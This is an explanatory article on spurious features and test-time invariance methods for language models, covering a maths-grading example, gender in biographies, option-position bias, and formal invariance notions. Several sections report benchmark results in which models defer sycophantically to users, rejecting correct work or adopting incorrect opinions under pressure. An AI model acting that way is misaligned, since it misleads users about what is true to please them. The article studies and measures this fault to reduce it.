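# Enforcing invariance to spurious features at test time in language models

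## Shortcuts, and what can be changed after a model is deployed

A machine-learning model takes a *shortcut* when it bases its answer on a *spurious feature*, one that merely happened to correlate with the right answer (the label) in the training data. That correlation may weaken or reverse after the model is deployed. Large language models take many kinds of shortcuts, and most known remedies act during training. A smaller group of methods acts at *test time*, when the deployed model receives inputs without labels. These methods aim for some form of *invariance*, which means that a prediction, its distribution or its error stays the same when the spurious feature changes.

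### How a shortcut arises

In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) built an experiment in which a model grades solutions to maths problems and the user ends each submission with a remark about the solution. They took problems with model-written solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked the solutions as right or wrong, and added one of three sentences at the end: "I think this solution is correct", "I think this solution is incorrect", or a statement that the user is unsure. The label is whether the solution is correct, and the user's remark is the spurious feature. The working is the *label-relevant content*, the part of the input that bears on the label whatever the user thinks.

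A model would learn to use the remark because it helps predict whether a solution is correct. Suppose that in the training data 95% of the correct solutions carry the approving remark and only 5% of the incorrect ones do. If the remark and the working are otherwise unrelated, the remark multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by 0.95/0.05, or 19. If the working alone would justify a 20% chance of correctness (odds of 1 to 4), the approving remark raises the odds to 19 to 4, or about 83%. This calculation is right for the training data, but it becomes a problem if the model still multiplies the odds by 19 when users are wrong more often.

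In principle, the model could have learned to read only the working. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, gives several reasons why this often doesn't happen. Training lowers the average error over a set of examples but doesn't specify how the model should do so. The model tends to rely on whichever feature is easier to learn, and it also tends to rely on the spurious feature when the relevant one is noisier. Both conditions plausibly hold for the grader, because checking a solution takes many steps, any of which can go wrong, while the remark is one sentence in a fixed place.

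The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do, whereas a photographer's signature on every waterbird picture would be an accident of the dataset. A model can learn a shortcut from either kind. Which features are spurious also depends on the task. If the task were to name the habitat, the bird would be the spurious feature.

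Following the user's opinion is called *sycophancy*, and in language models it has a further cause. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) summarises earlier work that traces it mainly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training stage that adjusts the model using people's ratings of answers. People may rate an agreeable answer above an accurate one.

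Two other cases have the same structure. In the first, a model reads a short biography and decides whether the person is an attorney or a paralegal. The job duties are label-relevant content, and the person's gender, which shows in names and pronouns, is the spurious feature. In the second, a model answers multiple-choice questions and favours certain letters or positions regardless of the text there. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open-weight model versions on every rotation of each question's options, so that each option appeared once at every letter. On benchmarks with at least three options, accuracy varied by an average of 16.7 percentage points depending on which letter held the correct answer.

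### Why an ordinary test set hides the fault

Developers usually test a model on data that resemble its training data, where the shortcut works. An extreme grader might judge solutions only by the remark attached to them, giving each one a 90% probability of being correct if the remark is approving and 10% if it is disapproving. Suppose this grader is tested twice on 100 solutions, half of them correct. In the first test, the remark is approving for 45 of the 50 correct solutions and disapproving for 45 of the 50 incorrect ones. In the second, it is approving for only 5 of the correct solutions and disapproving for only 5 of the incorrect ones.

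| Measure | Remark right 90 times in 100 | Remark wrong 90 times in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 10% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 0% |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.80 |

*Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where the model does worst. One of the four combinations here is incorrect solutions with an approving remark. The grader passes all of them, so its worst-group accuracy is zero in both tests. This is the only measure in the table that reveals the fault without a reversed test set, but it requires somebody to record the spurious feature for each example. In the first test, the groups that matter also hold only five solutions each, which would be too few for a reliable estimate with a less extreme grader.

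*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. In the first test, a random correct solution scores above a random incorrect one 81% of the time and ties 18% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.90. In the reversed test, it scores higher 1% of the time and ties 18% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.10. Chance is 0.5, and a value far below it means the model ranks the examples backwards.

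*Expected calibration error* is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. This grader is 90% confident in every verdict. It is right 90% of the time in the first test, so its calibration there is perfect, but only 10% of the time in the second, a gap of 0.80. Calibration can also change without affecting the ranking. Halving every score would change the calibration error but not the order of the solutions, so the AUROC would stay the same.

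Real models can come close to this caricature. Matton and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow task) six open-weight models of 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on maths data in which one designated remark accompanied 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones. On a test set of 2,600 examples with the two rates swapped, average AUROC was 0.062 or 0.077, depending on the kind of fine-tuning, and calibration error was about 0.89. Without any fine-tuning, the same models reached only 0.113 on the reversed set, with a calibration error of 0.704, so most of the reliance on the remark was there before fine-tuning. The models relied less on gender. On biographies with the association reversed, they scored 0.271 or 0.378 with fine-tuning and 0.762 without it. The AUROC of 0.113 measures reliance on the remark in a test designed to make it mislead, and doesn't estimate how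 often such a grader would err with ordinary users, who are sometimes right.

Seo and colleagues found the corresponding pattern in factual question answering. They asked 14 open-weight models about 42,000 questions, each question once alone, once with a correct opinion from the user and once with an incorrect one, and varied the wording of the opinion. Every model was most accurate with the correct opinion and least accurate with the incorrect one. If the users in a test set happened to be right, deference would raise the score, and a developer could easily mistake the deference for knowledge.

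### Whether current models still take these shortcuts

Language models do give in to a user who insists that correct work is wrong, though unevenly, and some of the strongest hardly do so on problems with exact answers. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models in October 2026 on 200 introductory engineering problems about trusses, which are jointed frameworks. Each model first attempted the problem itself. In a separate run, it received a correct worked solution from a student who insisted that it was wrong and demanded to know where the mistake was. On problems they had solved themselves, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct work in 1.6% of cases and GLM-5.3-Flash in 50.0%. The pooled rate was 12.4% for the ten proprietary models and 34.6% for the three open-weight ones.

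Skill at solving the problems was a poor predictor of resistance to sycophancy. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems but confirmed the student's correct work in only 78.0% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra solved 97.0% and confirmed correct work in 96.5%. Apostolakis and colleagues used a single wording and ran no control in which the student asks neutrally about correct work, so some of the rejections may reflect a general tendency to find fault. The student also claims that friends, the professor and the answer key all disagree with the solution. A reasonable tutor would give an answer key some weight, so part of what the benchmark counts as sycophancy is a response to claims that would often be informative.

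Other results are less encouraging. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user pressure eight widely used models over five messages. The models tended either to give in or, when instructed to put accuracy first, to become cold and dismissive. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) examines advice about decisions, which has no answer key. It reports that every model tested offered more considerations in the user's favour than against, with no significant trend among models released since 2024.

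Sycophancy rates from different studies don't form a reliable trend, because the tasks and the form of pressure differ. *BrokenMath* (2025) put GPT-5's rate at 29.0% when the user asked for a proof of a false theorem, and *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) found about 14% for GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 as tutors under pressure. Wording also affects the results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of one sycophancy benchmark, cites work in which phrasing the user's input as a question instead of an assertion changed the measured rate substantially. Seo and colleagues found the largest effect with "we think the answer is X", which lowered accuracy to 0.28 when the opinion was incorrect, 0.29 below the level without any opinion.

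Option order has become a smaller problem for large models, at least in English. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer at each of the four letters in questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The gap between the best and worst positions for the small Qwen3-1.7B was 15.3 points when it answered directly and 56.9 points when the prompt included five solved examples. For GPT-5.2, the gaps were 3.6 and 2.2 points. Models that write out long reasoning first were almost unaffected by position. But in Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even when told to think step by step.

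In the newest closed models, the effect of the order of answer options is hard to separate from randomness. Ok and colleagues compared how often a model's answer changed when they reordered the options with how often it changed when they repeated the question unchanged. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answer 1.6% of the time under reordering and 1.7% under repetition, and GPT-5.6 Terra 6.7% and 6.2%. Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answer clearly more often under reordering, 21.0% compared with 16.8%.

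*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) likewise reports that shuffling the options had no significant effect for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the American law-school admission test. But those models scored around 98%, which leaves little room for an effect to appear, so the result is weak evidence about harder questions. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study by Tamba in which position bias was detectable only for models with a base accuracy of roughly 60 to 95%.

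### Why most users cannot retrain the fault away

The standard remedies change what the model learns. Developers can balance or reweight the training data so that the remark no longer predicts the label, add a penalty that discourages the model from responding to the remark, or train on edited copies of each example in which the remark changes and the label stays the same. All of these require access to the weights, enough computing power to train the model, and usually labelled examples. A teacher who uses a commercial grader has none of these. The company that trained the model does, but it cannot foresee every feature that will mislead the model in somebody else's application. For sycophancy, Pulipaka and colleagues judge that no fix at the training stage is yet established, since even carefully filtered training data can produce it. Matton and colleagues' comparison suggests that balanced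 data help a great deal but do not fully solve the problem. Models they fine-tuned on balanced maths data reached an AUROC of 0.688 or 0.791 on the reversed test, compared with less than 0.08 for the models with the shortcut.

### What can be altered at test time

Someone who cannot retrain a model but knows which spurious feature it relies on can still intervene at five places. These interventions differ mainly in the access they require and whether they use gradient steps. A *gradient step* is a small change to a set of numbers in the direction that most improves an objective. Differentiating the objective through the model gives that direction. There are no labels at test time, so the objective has to come from the model's predictions or from a description of the spurious feature.

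| What changes | Access needed | Gradient steps at test time |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Full weights, and memory to update them | Yes |
| A tuned prompt | For a prompt made of vectors, the model's input layer and its gradients; for one made of words, queries only | Yes for vectors; a search over wordings needs none |
| Internal representations | The ability to read and overwrite the numbers inside the model as it runs | Only if the edit is optimised on the test inputs |
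| The input text | Queries, and an editor that makes the changes | No |
| The combination of several outputs | Answers or label probabilities; for some weightings, the probability of the whole input text | Usually no |

The methods in the first three rows are available mainly to people who run an open-weight model on their own machines, since commercial services seldom expose gradients or internal activations. Researchers have demonstrated the gradient-based methods mostly on vision-language models, such as CLIP, which relate images to text. Most of the direct evidence for models that classify text comes from the methods in the last two rows.

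In the grading example, those two rows correspond to removing the user's remark from the input before the model reads it, and to having a program produce three versions of the submission, one for each remark, and average the model's three verdicts. The program that makes the versions is the *editor*, and here it can follow a fixed rule. Gender is harder to edit because names, pronouns and sometimes other details reveal it. Matton and colleagues used a second language model, Claude Opus, to rewrite the biographies.

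Changing the option order takes only a shuffle, and one can also correct the model's output directly. Ok and colleagues estimated each model's general preference for each letter from a small unlabelled sample and divided it out of the output. That reduced the 16.7-point swing in accuracy to 9.6 points. Asking each question with the options in one order and then in reverse, and choosing the option whose two probabilities had the largest product, reduced the swing to 8.2 points but doubled the number of queries.

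Even these outer interventions can require more than a commercial service provides. A majority vote requires only the model's answers, while an average of verdicts requires the probability of each label. One of Matton and colleagues' weighting schemes uses the probability that the model assigns to the entire input text. They say this dependence on token probabilities is an obstacle to using the scheme with models available only through an API, the interface through which outside software queries a hosted model.

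## What it means for a prediction to be invariant

A grader's verdicts can be invariant to the user's remark in three senses: each verdict stays the same, the overall proportion of each verdict stays the same, or only the error rate stays the same. A method can achieve one of these without the others.

Z is the spurious feature, Y is the label, and Ŷ(z) is the prediction the model would make if Z had the value z and everything else that shaped the text were the same. Only one version of each text exists, so the predictions for other values of Z are for hypothetical texts.

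*Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* (Cotta and Maddison, 2024) compares the first three notions in the table below. The fourth comes from *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021). A *stratum* is a group of texts that share a value of a further measurement S, such as the field of law a person works in. *Risk* is the expected loss, where loss is a number that is larger for worse predictions.

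| Notion | What must hold for all values z and z′ | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual invariance | Ŷ(z) = Ŷ(z′) with probability 1 | The prediction for each individual |
| Intervention invariance | Ŷ(z) and Ŷ(z′) have the same distribution | The overall mix of predictions |
| Stratified invariance | Ŷ(z) and Ŷ(z′) have the same distribution given S = s, for every s | The mix of predictions within each stratum |
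| Risk invariance | The risk is the same however Z and Y are associated | The average error |

### Two people whose predictions flip

Suppose a model reads the biographies of Robin, an attorney, and Sam, a paralegal, and each biography could describe a man or a woman.

| | Written about a man | Written about a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for Robin (attorney) | Attorney | Paralegal |
| Prediction for Sam (paralegal) | Paralegal | Attorney |
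| Predicted attorneys | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Errors | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The model predicts one attorney and one paralegal whichever gender the biographies show, so intervention invariance holds. Counterfactual invariance fails for both biographies, because changing the gender flips each prediction. Fawkes and Evans (2023) use the same construction in a proof in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*. They toss one fair coin for the spurious feature and another for the individual, and set the outcome to 1 when the two coins differ. The outcome is then 1 half the time for either value of the feature, but changing the feature changes every individual's outcome.

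Stratified invariance reveals the flips when S puts Robin and Sam in different strata. If S is the person's true job, changing the gender reduces the share of attorneys predicted to be attorneys from 100% to zero, so stratified invariance fails. If S is the city and both live in the same one, stratified invariance holds despite the flips. Risk invariance fails because the model classifies every man correctly and every woman incorrectly, so its error rate depends on how many of the biographies are about women.

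We can replace Sam with Alex, a second attorney, whom the model classifies as a paralegal if a man and an attorney if a woman. The model then gets one of the two attorneys right, whether both are men or both are women. Risk invariance now holds, and so does stratified invariance with the true job as the stratum, yet the prediction for each person still changes with gender. Detecting this would require a finer stratum, such as the field of law.

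Risk invariance requires the average loss within each label to be the same at every value of Z. Otherwise, making the value with the higher loss more common would raise the risk. For predictions that are either right or wrong, this means the model must make errors at the same rate for male and female attorneys, and likewise for male and female paralegals. For predicted probabilities the condition is looser, because two different distributions of scores can have the same average loss.

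Stratified invariance ranges from intervention invariance, when there is a single stratum, to counterfactual invariance, when S records everything that determines how the model would respond to each version of a text. Invariance within fine strata implies invariance within any coarser strata made by merging them.

Cotta and Maddison tested whether finer strata make a real model treat individuals more consistently. They used a fault called semantic leakage, in which an irrelevant word influences the answer. For example, when told that a man likes koalas, GPT-4o mini said his favourite food was eucalyptus salad. They built three multiple-choice tasks and generated a paragraph for every combination of the irrelevant fact with three two-valued background facts, such as whether the person's grandfather was born in Thailand. They measured the share of backgrounds for which the model's answer stayed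 the same whatever the irrelevant fact was. The test-time method was *out-of-context prompting*, which rewrites the input with the misleading attribute replaced. The share of consistent answers generally rose as they gave the method one, two and then all three background facts as the stratum. It never reached 100%, and in one task it didn't rise at every step. There are only eight backgrounds, so a change in one moves the share by 12.5 percentage points, which makes the experiment stronger evidence that consistency tends to rise than of how much it rises.

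### Testing for invariance from ordinary data

Comparing a model's overall predictions for men and women can make the model appear to depend on gender even when it ignores gender completely. Suppose 80 of 100 attorneys and 20 of 100 paralegals are men, and the rest are women. A model that uses only the job duties and makes no errors will classify 80% of the men and 20% of the women as attorneys, because more of the men are attorneys. Comparing men and women within each job removes this gap, because the model classifies every attorney correctly whatever their gender.

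The true job works here because it is an *adjustment set*, a measurement S that meets two conditions. Within each stratum of S, a text's actual value of Z must carry no information about how the model would respond to any version of that text (*ignorability*), and every value of Z must have a probability strictly between 0 and 1 (*positivity*).

Cotta and Maddison's Lemma 1 states that if S is an adjustment set, the predictions are stratified invariant exactly when they are independent of Z given S. The proof takes two steps:

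P(Ŷ(z) = y | S = s) = P(Ŷ(z) = y | Z = z, S = s) = P(Ŷ = y | Z = z, S = s).

Ignorability justifies the first equality. The second holds because, for texts that really have the value z, the hypothetical prediction Ŷ(z) is the actual prediction Ŷ. Positivity ensures that the stratum contains such texts. The left side describes what would happen if somebody changed Z, while the right side is a rate that one can calculate from ordinary data. If either side is the same for every z, so is the other.

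In general, no test on the data can establish that S is an adjustment set, so the choice of S has to rest on a causal account of how the texts and labels arose. If the label shapes the text, as a person's occupation shapes their biography, the label can serve as S. In product reviews, the text shapes the label, because readers decide whether a review was helpful after it is written. Cotta and Maddison therefore compare the raw rates there, without adjustment. Online comments also come before their labels, but Cotta and Maddison assume that the way the comments were collected favoured some combinations of toxicity and group, which makes it necessary to adjust for the label. The raw comparison and the comparison within labels are known in the fairness literature as *demographic parity* and *equalised odds*, respectively. An analyst who picks the wrong causal account can run the wrong test and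 be unable to detect the mistake from the data.

When S is the label, the test also needs labels, which are missing at test time. Cotta and Maddison's rewriting method avoids this by having the language model predict S, but any guarantee then applies to the predicted strata, while they measure the remaining bias using the true strata. They define this bias as the largest gap, over all strata, between the rates of positive predictions at two values of Z, and estimate it from 200 texts per task. If these divide evenly among two labels and two genders, each rate comes from 50 texts, and the difference between two rates near one half has a standard error of about 0.10. Taking the largest of several such gaps also raises the estimate, so even a perfectly invariant model would usually show some bias.

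A model can pass the test exactly and still treat individuals inconsistently. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions puts a lower bound on the share of people whom a model treats consistently. With two genders and two possible predictions, a person's prediction can respond to gender in only four ways: always attorney, always paralegal, attorney only if a man, or attorney only if a woman. Suppose the model classifies half of the men and half of the women in a stratum as attorneys. The model would produce these counts if it treated everyone consistently, with half of the people "always attorney" and half "always paralegal", but also if it treated nobody consistently, with half "only if a man" and half "only if a woman".

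The rates sometimes limit how many people could get inconsistent predictions. If the model classified 95% of the men and 95% of the women as attorneys, each of the two inconsistent types could include at most 5% of people, so at least 90% would get the same prediction either way. The test is least informative about individuals when the predictions are evenly split.

Fawkes and Evans also prove that, among discrete causal models that satisfy the required independences, the counterfactually invariant ones have measure zero. Roughly, a model picked at random from this set would have no chance of being counterfactually invariant. This is a good reason not to infer individual consistency from a passed test, but a weaker reason to be pessimistic about methods that aim at consistency, since deleting the user's remark before the grader reads the submission guarantees it.

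### Why averaging over edits can fail an individual

Averaging the model's answers over edited versions of a text does not necessarily give each individual the same prediction whichever version arrived. It does for the user's remark, because the editor's fixed rule produces the same three submissions whatever the original remark was.

Gender is different because the editor has to guess. Suppose Robin plays rugby in the man's version of the biography and would have played netball in the woman's. An editor that receives the man's version doesn't know this, and writes a plausible woman's version in which she plays hockey. Had the woman's version arrived, the editor might have written a man's version with cricket. Say that the model gives these probabilities of "attorney":

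| Version that arrives | Its score | Score of the edited version | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, rugby | 0.9 | 0.5 (woman, hockey) | 0.7 |
| Woman, netball | 0.3 | 0.7 (man, cricket) | 0.5 |

Averaging has reduced the effect of gender from 0.6 to 0.2 without removing it. An effect can remain even if the editor has made no mistake. The editor may choose sports exactly as often as they occur among men and women like Robin, but those frequencies don't determine what this particular person would have done. Producing more edits reduces the randomness of relying on a single edit, but every edit is based on the text the editor received, and the two versions of Robin's biography give it different information.

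These differences can cancel when averaged over everyone in a stratum. Cotta and Maddison prove that random edits achieve stratified invariance if the text and S together reveal Z, and if the editor draws each new version from the correct distribution given the original text and S. The edited texts within a stratum then have the same distribution regardless of which versions the editor received. Cotta and Maddison call the requirement on the editor their strongest assumption, because a language model's training data rarely contain both versions of the same case.

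Training on the same kind of edits can do more than averaging over them at test time. The training data includes many people, each with a randomly chosen gender and an unchanged label, and in the limit of infinite data it contains every combination of gender and incidental detail. Cotta and Maddison note that if the edits follow the correct distribution, the algorithm then learns a counterfactually invariant predictor. Training changes how the model responds to every text, including texts that mention rugby or netball, whereas averaging only combines a few of the model's existing responses.

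Matton and colleagues prove that averaging over edits can make a predictor's risk invariant, but under stronger assumptions. They assume that the editor leaves the label-relevant content intact and that the model outputs the true probability of the label in the training data. In their setting, that probability depends only on the text's label-relevant content and the value of the spurious feature. Rugby and hockey could then affect the prediction only by revealing gender, and the problem in the table would not arise. A real model may respond to such details for other reasons.

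### The best predictor with invariant risk

A predictor that always gives the same answer is invariant in every sense in the first table, so invariance alone does not make a predictor accurate. Which invariant predictor has the lowest error depends on how the data are generated.

Matton and colleagues, following Makar and colleagues, assume a causal graph with four main elements: the label, the label-relevant content, the spurious feature and the text. The label affects the content, and the content and the spurious feature both affect the text. The label and the spurious feature are correlated, but neither causes the other. In the biographies, a person's occupation determines their duties, those duties and the person's gender both shape the text, and some outside influence has made one gender more common in one occupation.

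Writing C for the label-relevant content and X for the text, the graph lets one split the joint distribution into four factors:

P(Y) × P(Z | Y) × P(C | Y) × P(X | C, Z).

The test data may differ from the training data only in P(Z | Y), which can change in any way. A predictor is risk-invariant if its risk is the same for every choice of P(Z | Y). Makar and colleagues find the best such predictor by considering the one case in which Z and Y are independent.

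When Z and Y are independent, P(Z | Y) is just P(Z). Both C and Z can in principle be recovered from the text, so the probability of each label given the text is proportional to P(Y) × P(C | Y) × P(Z). The last term is the same for both labels and cancels, which leaves P(Y = 1 | C). Under the usual logistic loss, the true conditional probability has the lowest risk, so no predictor can have lower risk than P(Y = 1 | C).

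The predictor P(Y = 1 | C) uses only the content C. Its joint distribution with the label depends only on P(Y) and P(C | Y), which do not change, so its risk is the same across the whole family of distributions. Any other risk-invariant predictor also has constant risk, and that risk cannot be lower than the risk of P(Y = 1 | C) when the spurious feature and the label are independent. Therefore P(Y = 1 | C) is the best risk-invariant predictor, whatever the association between the spurious feature and the label.

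For the solution whose working alone justified a 20% chance of correctness, the best risk-invariant grader gives 20% whether the remark is approving or disapproving. A model that has learned the training distribution perfectly still multiplies the odds by 19 when the remark is approving and divides them by 19 when it is disapproving, which adds or subtracts log 19, or about 2.9, from the right log-odds. Matton and colleagues derive the same result for any spurious feature: the model's log-odds are the right log-odds plus log P(Z = z | Y = 1) − log P(Z = z | Y = 0). Both probabilities come from the training data, which someone with only the deployed model cannot see.

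The derivation assumes that the graph has no arrow from the spurious feature to the label-relevant content. This assumption would fail if firms gave men and women different duties, because gender would then affect the duties. Fawkes and Evans prove that for almost all discrete causal models, a predictor is counterfactually invariant only if it uses nothing that the spurious feature affects. If the feature affects everything in the input, the predictor must give a constant answer. The derivation also assumes that the feature and the content are unrelated once the label is known. This would fail if a user approved of solutions because they looked tidy, since the user's remark would then carry information about the working itself.

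### Where these ideas come from

Researchers developed these notions for training. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) proposes finding stable features by comparing several *environments*, which are labelled datasets collected under different conditions. For example, two schools might use the grader, with users right about their solutions 80% of the time at the first and 90% at the second. An approving remark should then multiply the odds that a solution is correct by 4 at the first school and by 9 at the second. No single rule that uses the remark is best at both schools, but a rule that uses only the working can be.

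Invariant risk minimisation turns this into an objective. It seeks a representation Φ of the input such that one classifier w on top of it is optimal in every environment at once, and among such representations it prefers the one with the lowest total risk. Each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own, and *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes the full problem as generally infeasible. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fixed the classifier at w = 1 and minimised

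Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Here Rₑ is the risk in environment e, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The gradient is zero when no small rescaling of the output would lower the risk in that environment, so the penalty is large when the best scale differs between environments.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested its method on images of handwritten digits. The label was whether the digit was below five, with 25% of the labels flipped at random. The digit's colour matched the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test images, while invariant risk minimisation reached 70.8% on the training environments and 66.9% on the test images. A model that saw only greyscale images reached 73.0% on the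 test images, and no model that ignores colour could exceed 75%.

The method therefore removed most of the reliance on colour without anyone identifying colour as the problem. It needs labelled data from environments in which the spurious correlation differs, and splitting one dataset at random doesn't provide this because both halves have the same correlation. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that the invariance carries over to new environments, but their proof covers only linear models and requires a number of environments that grows with the size of the representation. Makar and colleagues cite later work showing that models as flexible as deep networks can satisfy the objective without being robust.

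According to Fawkes and Evans, counterfactual invariance in its current form comes from Veitch and colleagues (2021). In the standard example, a film review's predicted sentiment shouldn't change when somebody replaces an actor's name. Veitch and colleagues' approach doesn't need several environments, but the developer must know the spurious feature and record its value for each training example. The developer then penalises the model for violating the independence that counterfactual invariance implies. The relevant independence depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label, so the developer must settle the causal direction before training. For the reasons Fawkes and Evans give, a model that satisfies this independence still isn't guaranteed to treat individuals consistently.

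Makar and colleagues likewise require labels for the spurious feature Z during training, but not afterwards. They weight each example by P(Y)P(Z)/P(Y, Z), so that the weighted data resemble data in which Y and Z are independent. If half of the solutions in the grading data are correct and the remark is right 95% of the time, a correct solution with an approving remark gets a weight of about 0.53 and one with a disapproving remark gets 10. Because a few heavily weighted examples make the estimates noisy, they add a penalty on differences between the model's internal representations at the two values of Z.

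In one set of chest X-rays used for training, the patient's sex predicted pneumonia 90% of the time. On test data without that association, the full method had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for weighting alone and 0.62 for ordinary training. With the association still in place, the full method scored 0.85. A predictor that used only the label-relevant content would have had the same AUROC in both tests, so the drop of 0.10 suggests that the model still relied somewhat on the patient's sex, even though sex was recorded for every training image.

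## When ignoring a correlated feature loses accuracy

A grader that ignores the user's opinion of a solution loses any information that opinion carries. If users are right 95% of the time, their opinion is good evidence, especially when the working is hard to follow. The best risk-invariant predictor is the best only among predictors whose risk stays the same when the correlation changes. For any one known correlation, a predictor that correctly uses the feature does at least as well.

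*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument with the example of a medical test. Suppose the test gives the right result for 95% of people with a disease and 95% of people without it, so a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 19. In a group where 1% of people have the disease, a positive result raises the odds from 1:99 to 19:99, a probability of 16%. In a group where 20% have it, the same result gives a probability of 83%. A doctor who ignored the patient's group would have to give both patients the same probability. The paper applies the same reasoning to classifiers. If an X-ray reveals the patient's sex, and the disease is more common in one sex in the hospital's current population, then sex provides prior information in addition to the signs of disease.

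A user's opinion can be evidence in the same way. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as updating towards a user's belief by more than its evidential value justifies, and *BASIL* (2025) measures how a user's stated belief changes a model's departure from Bayes' rule. On this view, a grader is right to move from 20% to 83% because of an approving remark if the remark is strong enough evidence to multiply the odds by 19. But *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* notes that the quantities needed for this calculation are usually unknown in ordinary conversation.

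### How likely the correlation must be to persist

Invariance costs the most when the rest of the text is uninformative. Suppose half of the solutions are correct, the working is illegible, and the remark agreed with the label 95% of the time in training. A grader that follows the remark is right 95% of the time if the correlation holds and 5% of the time if it reverses. The invariant grader can only guess, so it is right 50% of the time in both cases. If q is the probability that the correlation holds and reversal is the only alternative, the expected accuracy of following the remark is

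0.95q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.9q,

which exceeds 0.5 only when q is above one half. Following the remark therefore pays only if persistence is more likely than reversal.

The threshold is higher if confident errors are penalized heavily. Under logistic loss, a grader that reports 95% confidence in the remark has an average loss of 0.20 if the correlation holds and 2.85 if it reverses, while one that always reports 50% has a loss of 0.69. The confident grader then has the lower expected loss only if q is above about 81%. Someone who knew q could do better than either by reporting a probability of 0.05 + 0.9q that the remark is right, but q describes future users and can't be learned from the training data.

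The remark matters much less when the working is clear. If the working alone gives a 98% chance that the solution is correct (odds of 49 to 1), a disapproving remark lowers this to 72%, and the solution still passes. Because the remark shifts the odds by a factor of 19, it can change the verdict only if the working alone puts the probability between 5% and 95%. An invariant grader loses accuracy by ignoring the remark only in these ambiguous cases.

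### Re-estimating the correlation without labels

Sun and colleagues' alternative, *test-time label-shift adaptation*, measures the new correlation from unlabelled test inputs and adjusts its use of the feature to match. It assumes that p(x | y, z), the distribution of texts x given the label y and the spurious feature z, is the same in training and in use. Only the joint distribution p(y, z), the mix of labels and features, may change. This assumption is slightly less restrictive than the one used to derive the best risk-invariant predictor, because it also lets the overall share of correct solutions change.

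The method has four steps, with s for the source (training) data and t for the target (test) data:

1. Train a classifier to predict the label and the feature together, giving p_s(y, z | x), and calibrate its probabilities on held-out training data.
2. Estimate the new mix p_t(y, z) from a batch of unlabelled test inputs.
3. Reweight the classifier's output for each pair: p_t(y, z | x) ∝ p_s(y, z | x) × p_t(y, z) / p_s(y, z).
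4. Add up the result over z to get p_t(y | x), the probability of each label.

The third step applies Bayes' rule. Dividing by the old mix leaves something proportional to p(x | y, z), which by assumption hasn't changed. Multiplying by the new mix then gives the right probabilities for the new population. The same formula gives the risk-invariant predictor if the label and the feature are independent in the new mix and the feature doesn't affect the label-relevant content.

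A simplified grader shows how the second step can work without labels. Suppose the working is either convincing or unconvincing. In the training data, half of all solutions are correct, and 80% of correct solutions and 20% of incorrect ones have convincing working, regardless of the remark. At a new school, 100 submissions arrive with an approving remark, and only 26 have convincing working. If 95% of these solutions were correct, as with approved solutions in training, about 77 would have convincing working. To match the actual count, the share s of correct solutions must satisfy 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.26, so s is 10%, and approval at this school is a sign that the solution is wrong.

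For real classifiers, Sun and colleagues find the new mix by *expectation-maximisation*, which alternates between two calculations. The first uses the current estimate of the mix to compute the probability of each label-feature pair for every input. The second averages those probabilities over the batch to get a new estimate. In the example, the procedure starts from the training figure of 95%, so the odds are 19 × 4 for a solution with convincing working and 19 ÷ 4 for one without. These odds give probabilities of 98.7% and 82.6%, which average to a new estimate of 87% over the 26 convincing and 74 unconvincing solutions. Further rounds give 71%, 52%, 37% and 28%, and the estimate settles at 10%. Under weak conditions there is only one best estimate, so the starting point doesn't matter.

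The three possible graders would treat these 100 submissions quite differently:

| Grader | Convincing working | Unconvincing working | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the training correlation | 99% (pass) | 83% (pass) | 10 |
| Ignores the remark | 80% (pass) | 20% (fail) | 80 |
| Adapts to the new correlation | 31% (fail) | 3% (fail) | 90 |

Adaptation's average accuracy is ten points higher than invariance's because it fails every student who approved of their own solution. This includes all ten who were right, eight of whom had convincing working, so accuracy for this rare group falls to zero.

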